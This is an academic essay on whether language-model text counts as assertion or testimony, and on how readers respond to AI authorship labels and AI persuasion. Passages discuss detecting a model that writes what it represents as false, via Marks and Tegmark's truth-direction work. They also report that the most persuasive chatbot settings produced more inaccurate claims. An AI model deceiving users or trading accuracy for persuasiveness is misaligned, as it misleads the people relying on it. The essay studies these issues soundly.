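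*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes broad defences of machine minds like its own as rare. It takes no position on consciousness. Its attack on the "Just an X" fallacy is sound for the reason Scott Alexander gave about next-word prediction, and Millière and Buckner make a similar point.

The inference from answering questions to having a whole mind is weaker. Cappelen and Dever observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate over a long conversation, and that the impression may last because the illusion is better rather than because the model is an agent.

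The argument can also be reversed. Davidson used the connectedness of mental life to deny that Malcolm's dog had even one belief. Similarly, a critic can accept that answering requires beliefs and intentions, deny that ChatGPT has them, and conclude that it only produces what would be an answer if a person had written it. Everyday observation doesn't settle which argument is right, since people also say that a calculator gives the right answer without crediting it with beliefs. Testing the abilities separately would be more informative, and a system may have some without the others. Millière and Buckner report that Simon Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations, but doubt that these amount to stable beliefs, because a model's answers can change with the phrasing of the question. Butlin holds that a system can pursue goals without having desires.

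### What thinking adds to a notice

These definitions apply to whoever or whatever produced the notices, and six notices need only three rows.

| Producer | Responds aptly to anything | Represents, infers and plans | Has conscious experience | Interprets other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiker, copyist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor, wind | No | No, or barely | No | No |
| Language model, with or without data | Yes, over a wide range | Partly, in the models tested | Unknown | Disputed |

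Every row pairs a notice that informs walkers about the bridge with one that does not, or might not. The model, for instance, has the same abilities whether it is reporting a closure or supplying sample text. So even a walker who knew for certain whether machines think would not know from that which notices to believe. The sensor's notice, for example, is worth believing even though nothing thought about it.

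A model's inner process comes closest to mattering here, because one can ask about it in a particular case, such as whether a representation of this bridge led to these words. In longer texts, a reader who accepts a conclusion because of the reasons given for it is relying on those reasons having something to do with the conclusion. If a model copied the answer from a hint and made up the steps afterwards, the reader has still received the idea, and can check the steps if they are complete. A reader who cannot check them has been misled about how much support the idea has.

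Conscious experience matters for fewer texts, but it matters a great deal for those. Suppose the notice read, "I fell through this bridge last winter and I still dream about the water." A walker would learn that the bridge is dangerous, perhaps no matter who wrote it. But the sentence is also about a fear, and if the model that wrote it has never felt anything, there was no fear for the walker to learn about.

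## Assertion and testimony: who stands behind the words

A walker who reads a notice saying "I fell through this bridge last winter and I still dream about the water" may want to ask the writer which plank gave way. If a person wrote the notice, there is someone to ask, and someone to blame if the story is untrue. The words would mean the same if nobody stood behind them, so this accountability comes from the writer having used them to tell people something.

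### What telling adds to meaning

An actor playing Hamlet who says that he knew Yorick isn't claiming to have known anyone called Yorick, and someone who says "I promise to visit you" in their sleep hasn't promised anything, although both utter meaningful sentences. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, use examples like these to distinguish uttering a sentence from performing a speech act, such as asserting, promising or warning. Someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania commits to its being true. Others may accuse them of a mistake if it is false, and of something worse if they were lying or had no grounds for the claim.

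To assert something is to say it in a way that makes the speaker answerable for its truth. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro 2018) compares two explanations of what being answerable involves. On the account that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce, people who assert something accept a liability if it turns out to be false. On Robert Brandom's, they take on a duty to give reasons when challenged. A hiker who puts up a notice that a bridge is closed must, on Peirce's account, take the blame if it is open. On Brandom's, the hiker must have an answer to "How do you know?" even if the bridge is closed. Shapiro finds Brandom's account easier to defend. The choice between the accounts matters for chatbots, because a chatbot will answer "How do you know?" whenever asked, but it is hard to see what penalizing one would involve.

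Testimony is telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, illustrates the main dispute with an example. A friend who is usually right tells you that the main road is closed, and so does a new neighbour you know nothing about. Reductionists say that you are entitled to believe the friend but not the neighbour, because you need positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Their opponents say that having no reason for doubt is enough. One reductionist, Elizabeth Fricker, holds that a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said something, and trust the speaker only if that explanation includes both sincerity and competence.

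A walker who reads an unsigned notice knows even less than the person listening to the neighbour. A signature helps because it connects the notice to a record.

### The argument that machine-written text is not testimony

TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* is mostly about this side of language. Its argument runs as follows:

1. When people read one another's words, they care mainly about the mental states that produced them.
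2. As of 2025, text from a language model does not have those mental states behind it.
3. So it cannot do the communicative work that human text does.
4. So nobody should share it as if someone had written it, and it is unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT supports the first premise by imagining two people who follow different trains of thought and publish identical texts. The difference matters because readers do more than take in a text. They ask for examples and want to know which possibilities the writer considered and rejected. They also keep track of how reliable a writer is, often separately for each subject, since a friend you trust about mathematics may be a poor judge of people. The writer has staked some reputation on the claim and can't later withdraw that stake by saying the text was only chatbot output.

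Keeping score also means tracing claims to their source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David decides that Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, so David has only one witness, though he thinks he has two.

Chatbots make this mistake easy, and the earlier figures for the bridge show how large it can be. One notice raised the chance of closure from 10% to about 68%, because a notice is 19 times as likely on a closed day as on an open one. In terms of odds, it multiplied the starting 1 to 9 by 19. A second notice from a hiker who checked independently multiplies the odds by 19 again:

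(1/9) × 19 × 19 ≈ 40 to 1, or about 98%.

If both hikers copied the same answer from a chatbot with the same error rates, the second notice adds no evidence, and the right figure is still 68%.

Undisclosed machine text also distorts individuals' track records. Suppose a hiker, Ann, is right in nine notices out of ten and a chatbot in six. Ann puts up ten of her own notices and ten of the chatbot's, all under her name. Walkers who keep count will find that "Ann" is right 15 times in 20, or 75%, and will trust her own notices too little and the chatbot's too much. If the chatbot were more accurate than Ann, they would trust her notices too much and the chatbot's too little. A label would help in both cases, so this part of TsviBT's argument does not depend on the chatbot being unreliable or mindless.

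The second premise is narrower than it looks. In the comments, TsviBT accepts that a model may well have whatever mental states a person needs for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. But TsviBT thinks it lacks the deeper activity that produces concepts, and an ongoing investigation behind the text. Readers can watch a human writer's thought change over several essays, but TsviBT says they will never hear back about a chatbot's essay.

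### What the commenters replied

Several commenters objected that much reading does not depend on the writer's mind. One said they would gladly read a proof from a future model if a proof checker had verified it, code for a fractal that nobody had seen before, or forecasts from a system that had beaten human experts on similar questions. TsviBT answered that the list left out claims that are hard to check and that somebody has staked a reputation on. Both points seem right. Together they limit the first premise to texts that readers have to take on trust, which still include expert opinion, eyewitness reports and anything about the writer's own life.

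Another commenter pointed out that many people also face no consequences for what they write, including academics who committed fraud and never went to jail. This is true, but it is a reason to trust those people less, as TsviBT's scorekeeping implies.

A different objection was that most people neither write everything themselves nor paste in a chatbot's output unchanged. Someone may ask for one synonym, trade drafts with a program for an hour, or request an essay on seventeenth-century Spain and post it unread. TsviBT had already granted that the case against machine-written text weakens the more a person changes the text. Commenters discussed a well-regarded post on the same forum, which its author had generated with Claude and then edited heavily. The post said that the author had spent a lot of unsupervised time online as a teenager, and one reader wondered whether that was true of anybody.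 The author had published the first draft, written before Claude was involved, and it contained the remark word for word. So the testimony was the author's, even though Claude had written much of the text around it.

The objection that has gained the most strength since 2025 concerns investigation. A commenter had given GPT-5 a scientific task and watched it write code, look things up and correct itself. The commenter said it failed only to learn from the exchange, because nobody updated its weights. TsviBT replied that the relevant kind of investigation ends in interesting new concepts. That reply is much weaker now that Khanna, Putterman and Song have credited a model with the main ideas of an algorithm that researchers had sought for decades, and an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has relied on a code that Moshkovitz called completely new. TsviBT's complaint that readers don't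 hear back has held up better. The model may correct itself for another user, but whoever read the first version won't know unless a person or an operator has arranged to tell them.

### Whose testimony it is

TsviBT makes a separate point that holds even if all these replies are right. If language models are or become genuine minds, TsviBT writes, their text "is not your testimony", so someone who posts a model's essay as their own has passed off another mind's word as theirs. A commenter compared this to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft and not reading the result closely, which was always bad manners but used to be too expensive to be a widespread problem.

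The comparison also shows how the text can become the poster's testimony. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's sentences has asserted them, and can't blame the speechwriter when one proves false. People can adopt words they did not choose, but what this requires depends on the claim. Anyone who has seen the bridge or the sensor's reading can adopt "The bridge is closed", while only the person who fell in can adopt a sentence about dreaming of the water.

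TsviBT doubts that adoption is often worthwhile, since anyone who has thoroughly investigated a chatbot's surprising claim "obviously can write something much better". That is sometimes true, and the three computer scientists did simplify and clarify what the model gave them. But it seems unlikely to be true of someone who knows a subject well but writes badly, or is writing in a fourth language. Such a person can still check every sentence and stand behind it.

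### Can a program assert anything?

If the poster has not adopted the text, perhaps the program itself has asserted something. Philosophers disagree about this, mainly over which human abilities assertion requires.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a machine that prints out whatever its internal state represents. If it prints something else, it has broken down, not lied, because it has no way to try to make anyone believe what it takes to be false. He thought that asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes, so such a machine asserts things only in an impoverished sense. By contrast, a warden who writes "closed" about an open bridge may have misread an instrument or may be lying to keep walkers away, and these are different faults. Reto Gubelmann argued along similar lines in 2024 that language models have no intentions and so perform no speech acts at all.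 Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, count Gubelmann among those who also stress that the models have no interests of their own.

Bernard Williams thought a machine could not support the distinction between being mistaken and being insincere. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) replied with the example of a satellite navigation system whose engineers are paid by a coffee chain to make it misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass the chain's shops. The system works as designed but misleads the driver. This is a good example of insincere machine speech, but the insincerity seems to belong to the chain and the engineers. A program would itself be insincere only if it represented a statement as false and asserted it anyway. Williams and Bayne describe experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that make this idea testable. Marks and Tegmark found patterns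 inside two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true, and by shifting these patterns they got the models to treat false statements as true. If such methods become reliable, researchers could tell a model that is mistaken from one that writes what it represents as false, and Bernard Williams's distinction would apply to machines.

*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches Gubelmann's conclusion with a different argument. It argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds is a matter of understanding causes, and that speech acts require understanding other minds. The first premise draws on Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing that two things go together and finding out what happens when one of them is changed. It fits a program that only absorbs text much better than it fits the one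 that repaired Kelsey Piper's video game, which changed the code and checked whether the game ran. The last premise is also doubtful, because Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults often talk to each other without working out what the other person thinks.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion that do not mention understanding. First, the system's outputs must have the function of describing things. A model trained only to continue text does not meet this requirement, but one trained further for correctness may. Second, those who deal with the system must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning requires that other people keep track of the system's credibility, that the system be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for it. Today's chatbots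 meet the first of these three conditions and arguably the second, since human ratings shape them. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third, which would probably require them to be conscious or to care about something.

To show why the third is needed, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its loss of credit, but nobody would say they had punished it or that it had asserted anything.

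The thermometer might also fail because it can only give a temperature. But a requirement that credibility matter to the speaker is hard to apply to some people. A dying witness who has no further use for a good name can still testify, and courts have traditionally given dying declarations special weight. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that they are asking what an agent is capable of, not what it cares about at a particular moment. Even so, the loss may not have to fall on the program, since a chatbot's maker loses customers when the chatbot gives bad answers.

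Williams and Bayne think chatbots are a borderline case of assertion. They compare them to a toddler who, asked what she did today, says "zoo!" She knows roughly what the word means and is answering a question, but she may have a poor grasp of what her listener knows, and she doesn't care about her reputation. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, rather than setting an age at which children start to assert things. Chatbots have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. They are much better than a toddler at defending their claims, explaining them and retracting them when shown to be wrong, but it is doubtful whether they have beliefs and intentions. Green and Michel reject the idea that a speech act can be partly performed, since people either promise or don't.

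The toddler seems a fair comparison in ability, but it doesn't show who is responsible when a listener is misled. If a neighbour drives to the zoo because the child said "zoo!" and finds it shut, nobody thinks the child owes an apology, and people would fault the neighbour for not asking a parent.

### Speaking for someone else

That thought leads to the view that machines speak as proxies. In Nickel's example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy wholewheat flour. He doesn't know the price or the brands, so she has to use her own judgement, but questions about the purchase go to him. Likewise, a program may compose a message that no person had in mind, such as Nickel's driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, with a warning about a roundabout at step 110. The content comes from the program, but the responsibility lies with a person or company or, if nobody has arranged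 otherwise, with no one.

Green and Michel defend a similar view. A representative who announces that her council approves money for a bus station is not approving anything herself, and may have voted against it. A machine that issues traffic fines for a police department can speak for the department in the same way. They add that a machine with no one to speak for may still signal, as a brightly coloured frog signals that it is poisonous.

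Williams and Bayne raise two problems with treating chatbots as proxies. The first is that a general chatbot usually has no one in Bart's position to stand behind its words. An algorithm produces its outputs without anyone's direct involvement, as Ori Freiman has stressed, and its maker has not endorsed them all in advance. The second, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that "proxy" can mean two different roles. Someone who reads out a script is only a channel, and a chatbot is more than that. A spokesperson who can improvise makes their own assertions about what the employer thinks, and so needs all the abilities whose absence in chatbots was the original problem.

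The first problem does limit the proxy view to programs that someone has put to work on their own behalf. The view covers the park that installed the model with data, but not a student asking ChatGPT about the Thirty Years' War. The second problem seems weaker. A spokesperson needs a mind only if we want to hold the spokesperson responsible as well as the employer. If only the employer is responsible, it is enough that the employer chose to let the words go out in its name. Nickel's account works this way, because he expects law and convention to assign the responsibility.

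### Does testimony need a speaker who believes it?

Even if the program asserts nothing, a reader might still be entitled to believe its output. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave the best-known argument that speakers can pass on knowledge without believing what they say. In *Learning from Words* (2008), she describes Stella, a teacher and devout creationist who thinks evolutionary theory is false but considers it her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. Stella tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her, and it seems clear that they now know it, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words and not from the speaker's beliefs, so what matters is whether the words are reliable.

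If having an idea means believing it, Stella's case counts strongly against the thinking-speaker requirement. It gives less support to the view that machines communicate, because Stella understands evolution, takes responsibility for teaching it properly, and relies on biologists who do believe it. With the model's notice, the first person to believe that the bridge is closed may be a walker who reads it. Lackey's principle would still let the walker learn from the notice if the sensor and the model are reliable. But she was writing about acts of communication, and the dispute is over whether the notice is one.

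Richard Moran thinks that reliability leaves out what is special about being told something. In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) he builds on Grice's contrast between the photograph and the drawing. A photograph is evidence whatever anyone meant by it. A person who tells you something freely takes responsibility for its truth, and this assurance gives you a reason to believe it that you would not get by observing the person as you would an instrument. Moran doesn't require the teller to believe what they say either. Stella gives her pupils an assurance, and so does a liar. On Moran's view, the model with data gives the walker evidence, as a photograph does, unless the park has given an assurance through it.

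Lackey objects that an unreliable speaker's assurance is no reason to believe anything. She also describes an eavesdropper who has been given no assurance but seems to have as good a reason to believe what he overhears as the person addressed. If a hiker overhears a warden telling somebody else that the bridge is closed, the hiker should turn back too. This looks right about knowledge. But if the bridge turns out to have been open, the person the warden addressed has a complaint that the hiker lacks, or has only in a weaker form. Lackey's account is therefore the better guide to whether a notice is worth believing, and Moran's to whether its reader has been wronged.

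Freiman argues that philosophers designed the concept of testimony around human beings. In "AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony" (2024), he identifies three assumptions that exclude machines: that they have no intentions, that nobody can assess them by the standards we apply to speakers, and that they are not proper objects of trust. He proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for outputs that look like testimony and that people take as such. In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever similarly called current theories of assertion parochial. Williams and Bayne reply that such a criticism requires building a more general theory and showing that it is better, which Cappelen and Dever did not do.

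Freiman's first assumption is not circular, because requiring an intention passes the two-part test, as Chiang's definition did. The assumption about trust is more vulnerable. Freiman and Boaz Miller earlier described a "quasi-trust" that rests on expectations about how a device *ought* to perform, not just on how it has performed so far. A walker who relies on an official warning system, for example, thinks it ought to be right, and feels let down by a false alarm, not merely surprised.

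Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that most people already treat chatbots as informants. They cite chatbots, accept their corrections, and argue with them as nobody would argue with a thermometer. Yet they dismiss anything a chatbot writes about its own feelings. Petruzella thinks they stop treating it as an informant just where doing so would create moral obligations.

People may argue with a chatbot simply because arguing often improves the next answer. A chatbot's factual claims also differ in principle from its reports of feelings. A user can check what it writes about the Battle of Hastings, and a record of such checks supports trust in its next claim of that kind, but no one can check its reports of feelings. Petruzella considers this difference real but less decisive than it seems. DuVall applies the main theories of testimony and concludes that a language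 model can sometimes be a credible expert but never a credible ordinary testifier. This sounds less odd if expertise rests on a record of being right, while trust in ordinary testimony also depends on the speaker's reasons for giving it.

### Who answers for a false notice

Suppose the bridge was open, but a walker took a ten-mile detour because of a model-written notice that it was closed. Whoever is responsible may owe the walker several things, and the candidates for responsibility differ in which of these they can provide.

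| What the walker may want | The model | The park that runs it | A hiker who posted a chatbot's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason it said "closed" | It can write one, which may not be the real one | The sensor's records | "A chatbot said so", unless the hiker checked |
| A correction | Only if someone has given it control of the sign | Yes | Yes |
| Payment for a lost day | No, it owns nothing | Possibly, depending on the law | Possibly, depending on the law |
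| More care in future | Only if someone changes the system | Yes | Yes |

If the sensor had failed, the model accurately passed on a bad reading, and the complaint is about maintenance. If the sensor correctly reported an open bridge and the model wrote "closed", the fault arose in the model, but the park decided to show its sentences to walkers without checking them. The company that trained the model may share the blame if it sold the model as fit for safety warnings, much as a brake manufacturer may for a crash. These responsibilities don't depend on anyone at the park having meant the particular sentence. Suppose the notice had also recommended a ford upstream, which nobody at the park had ever thought about, and a walker was swept off their feet there. The park would still have to answer for the advice, even though it had no speaker meaning to defend.

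Nickel foresaw that companies would try to use this gap. He imagined an airline whose automated ticket seller had missed a price rise, and which claimed that the sales were not binding because they did not reflect its intentions. A Canadian tribunal heard a similar case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement fare after his journey, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this remarkable, and ordered the airline to pay.

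Suppose, by contrast, that the hiker asked a chatbot whether the bridge was open, got the answer "closed" from a program with no access to the sensor, and wrote "The bridge is closed" on the post. He has asserted this, and he is as responsible for it as if he had passed on a rumour. If he had written "A chatbot says the bridge is closed", he would have asserted only that the chatbot gave that answer, which is true, and walkers could have given the message the little weight it deserves. If someone else had found a printout of the model's sample sentence and pinned it up, that person would be responsible for it, and neither the model nor the user who asked for an example would have told anyone anything.

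*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that naming an owner is not always enough, because some speech acts create an obligation from a particular speaker to a particular hearer. If the model adds "We will text you when the bridge reopens", the walker is entitled to a text, but it is not obvious that the park promised one. The paper finds that the chatbot itself is the most natural holder of the commitment, which leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and widening the notion of responsibility. A reason to resist the second option comes from the computational linguist David Schlangen (2025), who holds that nothing counts as a commitment unless someone would suffer for breaking it. An organisation can suffer for breaking a promise, so the simpler remedy is to treat the park as having promised whatever its system promises. Where no organisation has deployed the program,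 as with the student and the Thirty Years' War, the gap may be real, and users do better to treat the answer as a lead to follow up.

Readers can also rely less on anyone's word when a claim comes with its grounds. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, considers a citizen who asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary is seriously corrupt, and argues that on matters this grave a machine should give a flat yes or no only with a certificate that an auditor can check and the public can contest. A modest version for the footpath notice would read: "The bridge is closed. Deck sensor, 6.40 this morning. To report a mistake, ring the park office." A walker who reaches the post at dusk can see that the reading is old, and one who finds the bridge open knows whom to tell.

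## How readers respond when they learn a machine wrote the text

Researchers have tested how readers respond to machine-written text by showing people the same policy arguments, stories or poems and changing only what they say about the source. A park could run a similar test with a notice that reads "The bridge is closed", signing some copies "automatic system" and others with a warden's name. If as many people turned back at the first version as at the second, walkers would be accepting the warning without supposing that a person was behind it. Other researchers have measured how far a conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions. All these experiments measure readers, so none could show that a program meets Grice's conditions, which concern what the producer of the words intends.

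### Whether readers can tell without a label

Labels matter because most people don't recognise machine-written text for themselves. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-presentations and were right 50–52% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers in Porter and Machery's 2024 study of poetry did slightly worse than guessing, at 46.6%.

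Knowing the subject does not help people much in telling machine-written text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell an expert's mental health advice from a program's, and another in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people. As a group, they could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine had written an article, though those who reported more expertise did better.

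People who often use language models seem to be much better at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to judge 300 non-fiction articles, some of them written by GPT-4o, Claude and o1. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) reports 87.6% accuracy for 19 annotators across nine languages. Both groups were small and skilled, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released much stronger models since the first study, so people may find the newest text harder to recognize. Language models don't have this difficulty. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 971 of 973 texts, although it attributed nearly every text by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude.

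Ordinary readers may fail to recognize AI-generated text partly because they take readability as a sign of human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and found the AI one easier to read about 70% of the time, but they tended to assume that a person had written the easier one. Feedback on their answers weakened this tendency.

### Labels and persuasion

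The most direct test of whether an authorship label changes a text's effect on opinion is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024 the researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

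Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The AI label and no label had almost the same effect. The labels did not reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

The experiment cannot rule out a small penalty for the AI label. A loss of 2.89 points would be about 30% of the whole effect. Among participants who believed what they had been told, the estimated loss was 1.82 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Older participants responded about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views and had GPT-4o argue from evidence and expert opinion, so labels might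 matter more for an emotional appeal.

Other studies seem to contradict this result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI than when the same arguments were labeled as coming from a human. But people may judge an argument less persuasive and still be influenced by it. In another experiment in the survey, people thought a source less competent once they knew it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use its advice. Labels may also have side effects. The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

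Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the message. Of these, 94.6% believed it, and their opinions still shifted about as much as those of other participants. The arguments therefore influenced them without their assuming a human speaker. They may have imagined another kind of speaker, perhaps the program itself or whoever asked it for the message, but the experiment did not test for this. Still, if an idea is content that many minds can grasp, these readers evidently got one from a text they believed no person had worded.

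### How far chatbots change beliefs

Conversation changes people's opinions more than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade each person on one of 707 political issues. A control group had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o for a few minutes changed opinions by 2.94 points (41%) more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

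The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

This sounds reassuring until one looks at the facts. Using models and professional fact-checkers, Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

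| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use information. A model that makes more claims is more persuasive, and it also gets more of them wrong.

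*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main result with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, comparing them with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The models beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A model's advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed.

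Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to discuss politics with a stranger, which few people do for long in ordinary life. It is also uncertain whether conversation persuades better, because Argyle et al. (2025) found that messages inviting interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Still, at least for political argument, these results fit poorly with TsviBT's claim that readers care mainly about the mental states behind the words. People responded to the number of claims, whether a person or a machine made them. They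 also believed false claims about as readily as true ones, so a change of belief is weak evidence that a reader has learned anything.

### Labels and ratings

Labels saying who wrote a text affect readers' ratings more clearly than their opinions. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read a poem or story and rated it on qualities such as creativity and enjoyment. Everyone in a comparison read the same text, but the researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had.

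The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, and *The authenticity penalty*, a summary in a trade magazine, reports its size as 0.24 standard deviations. At that size, a random reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The effect is small, but it persisted when the researchers gave the AI a name and a gender, and when they used prize-winning stories written by humans.

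Readers who don't know a text's source often prefer the machine's work, so the text itself doesn't explain why they react badly to learning that a machine wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reported on Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg's study of 1,682 people, which used three stories by people and three by ChatGPT, with labels that were sometimes false. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, participants rated the ChatGPT stories higher on average, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. Porter and Machery had found the same pattern with poems. SmarterX reports that 54% of the 86,000 people who took a New York Times quiz preferred passages by a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, to ones by authors such as Hilary Mantel. Critics objected that a few sentences are not enough to judge a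 writer by.

Trained readers are harder to please than others, but they sometimes prefer machine-written text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human excerpts to those of a model given only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model further on a particular author's books, such readers had an estimated 58% chance of preferring its writing for quality, compared with 70% for other college-educated readers.

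Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, studied the effects of a text and its authorship label together. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own versions in 30 of those styles. They asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched each style.

| What the judges saw | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
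|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' by 34.3. Some of the effect on people may come from respect for Queneau, whom the human label named. Haverals and Martin found the same bias when they repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they repeated it only with the AI judges.

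Since the words were identical, readers who marked a text down because of its label were not responding to its content. The experiments cannot show whether they were right to do so. Lower ratings also do not always change behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story by GPT-4, telling half that the novelist Jason Brown wrote it and half that ChatGPT did. The second group rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. But when Abel and Johnson offered the ending in exchange for part of a fifty-cent bonus, or for a few minutes of typing, both groups were willing to give up about the same amount. Even the people who said they would pay more for human writing did not. They may have overstated their preference, or they may have wanted to know how the story ended whoever wrote it.

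The label also changed what people took the story to be about. Readers who thought ChatGPT had written the story were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect its hero, a professor struggling with the rise of AI, to use AI for his own novel. They used the supposed author as a clue to what would happen next, much as Wilson and Sperber would expect.

### Dislike of AI, or a guess about effort?

Readers might mark a text down because they dislike AI, or because they infer that little effort went into it. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, come closest to separating these two explanations. They gave each of 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude and either said that a person wrote it, said that Claude wrote it, or named no author. Participants then gave ratings out of seven and guessed how long the story had taken to write.

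| Label | Average rating | Typical guess at writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| No author given | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The guesses about effort differ enormously, while the differences in rating are small enough to be chance. The gap in rating between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations. This does not refute Raj, Berg and Seamans, because an experiment with 254 people could easily miss an effect as small as the one they found. But it shows that people can infer a huge difference in effort and hardly change their rating.

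Effort may still matter a little. Among people who saw the Claude label, those who guessed a longer writing time enjoyed the story more, though enjoying it may have led them to guess a longer time. People who felt positive about AI were much more willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those who felt negative preferred it under a human name.

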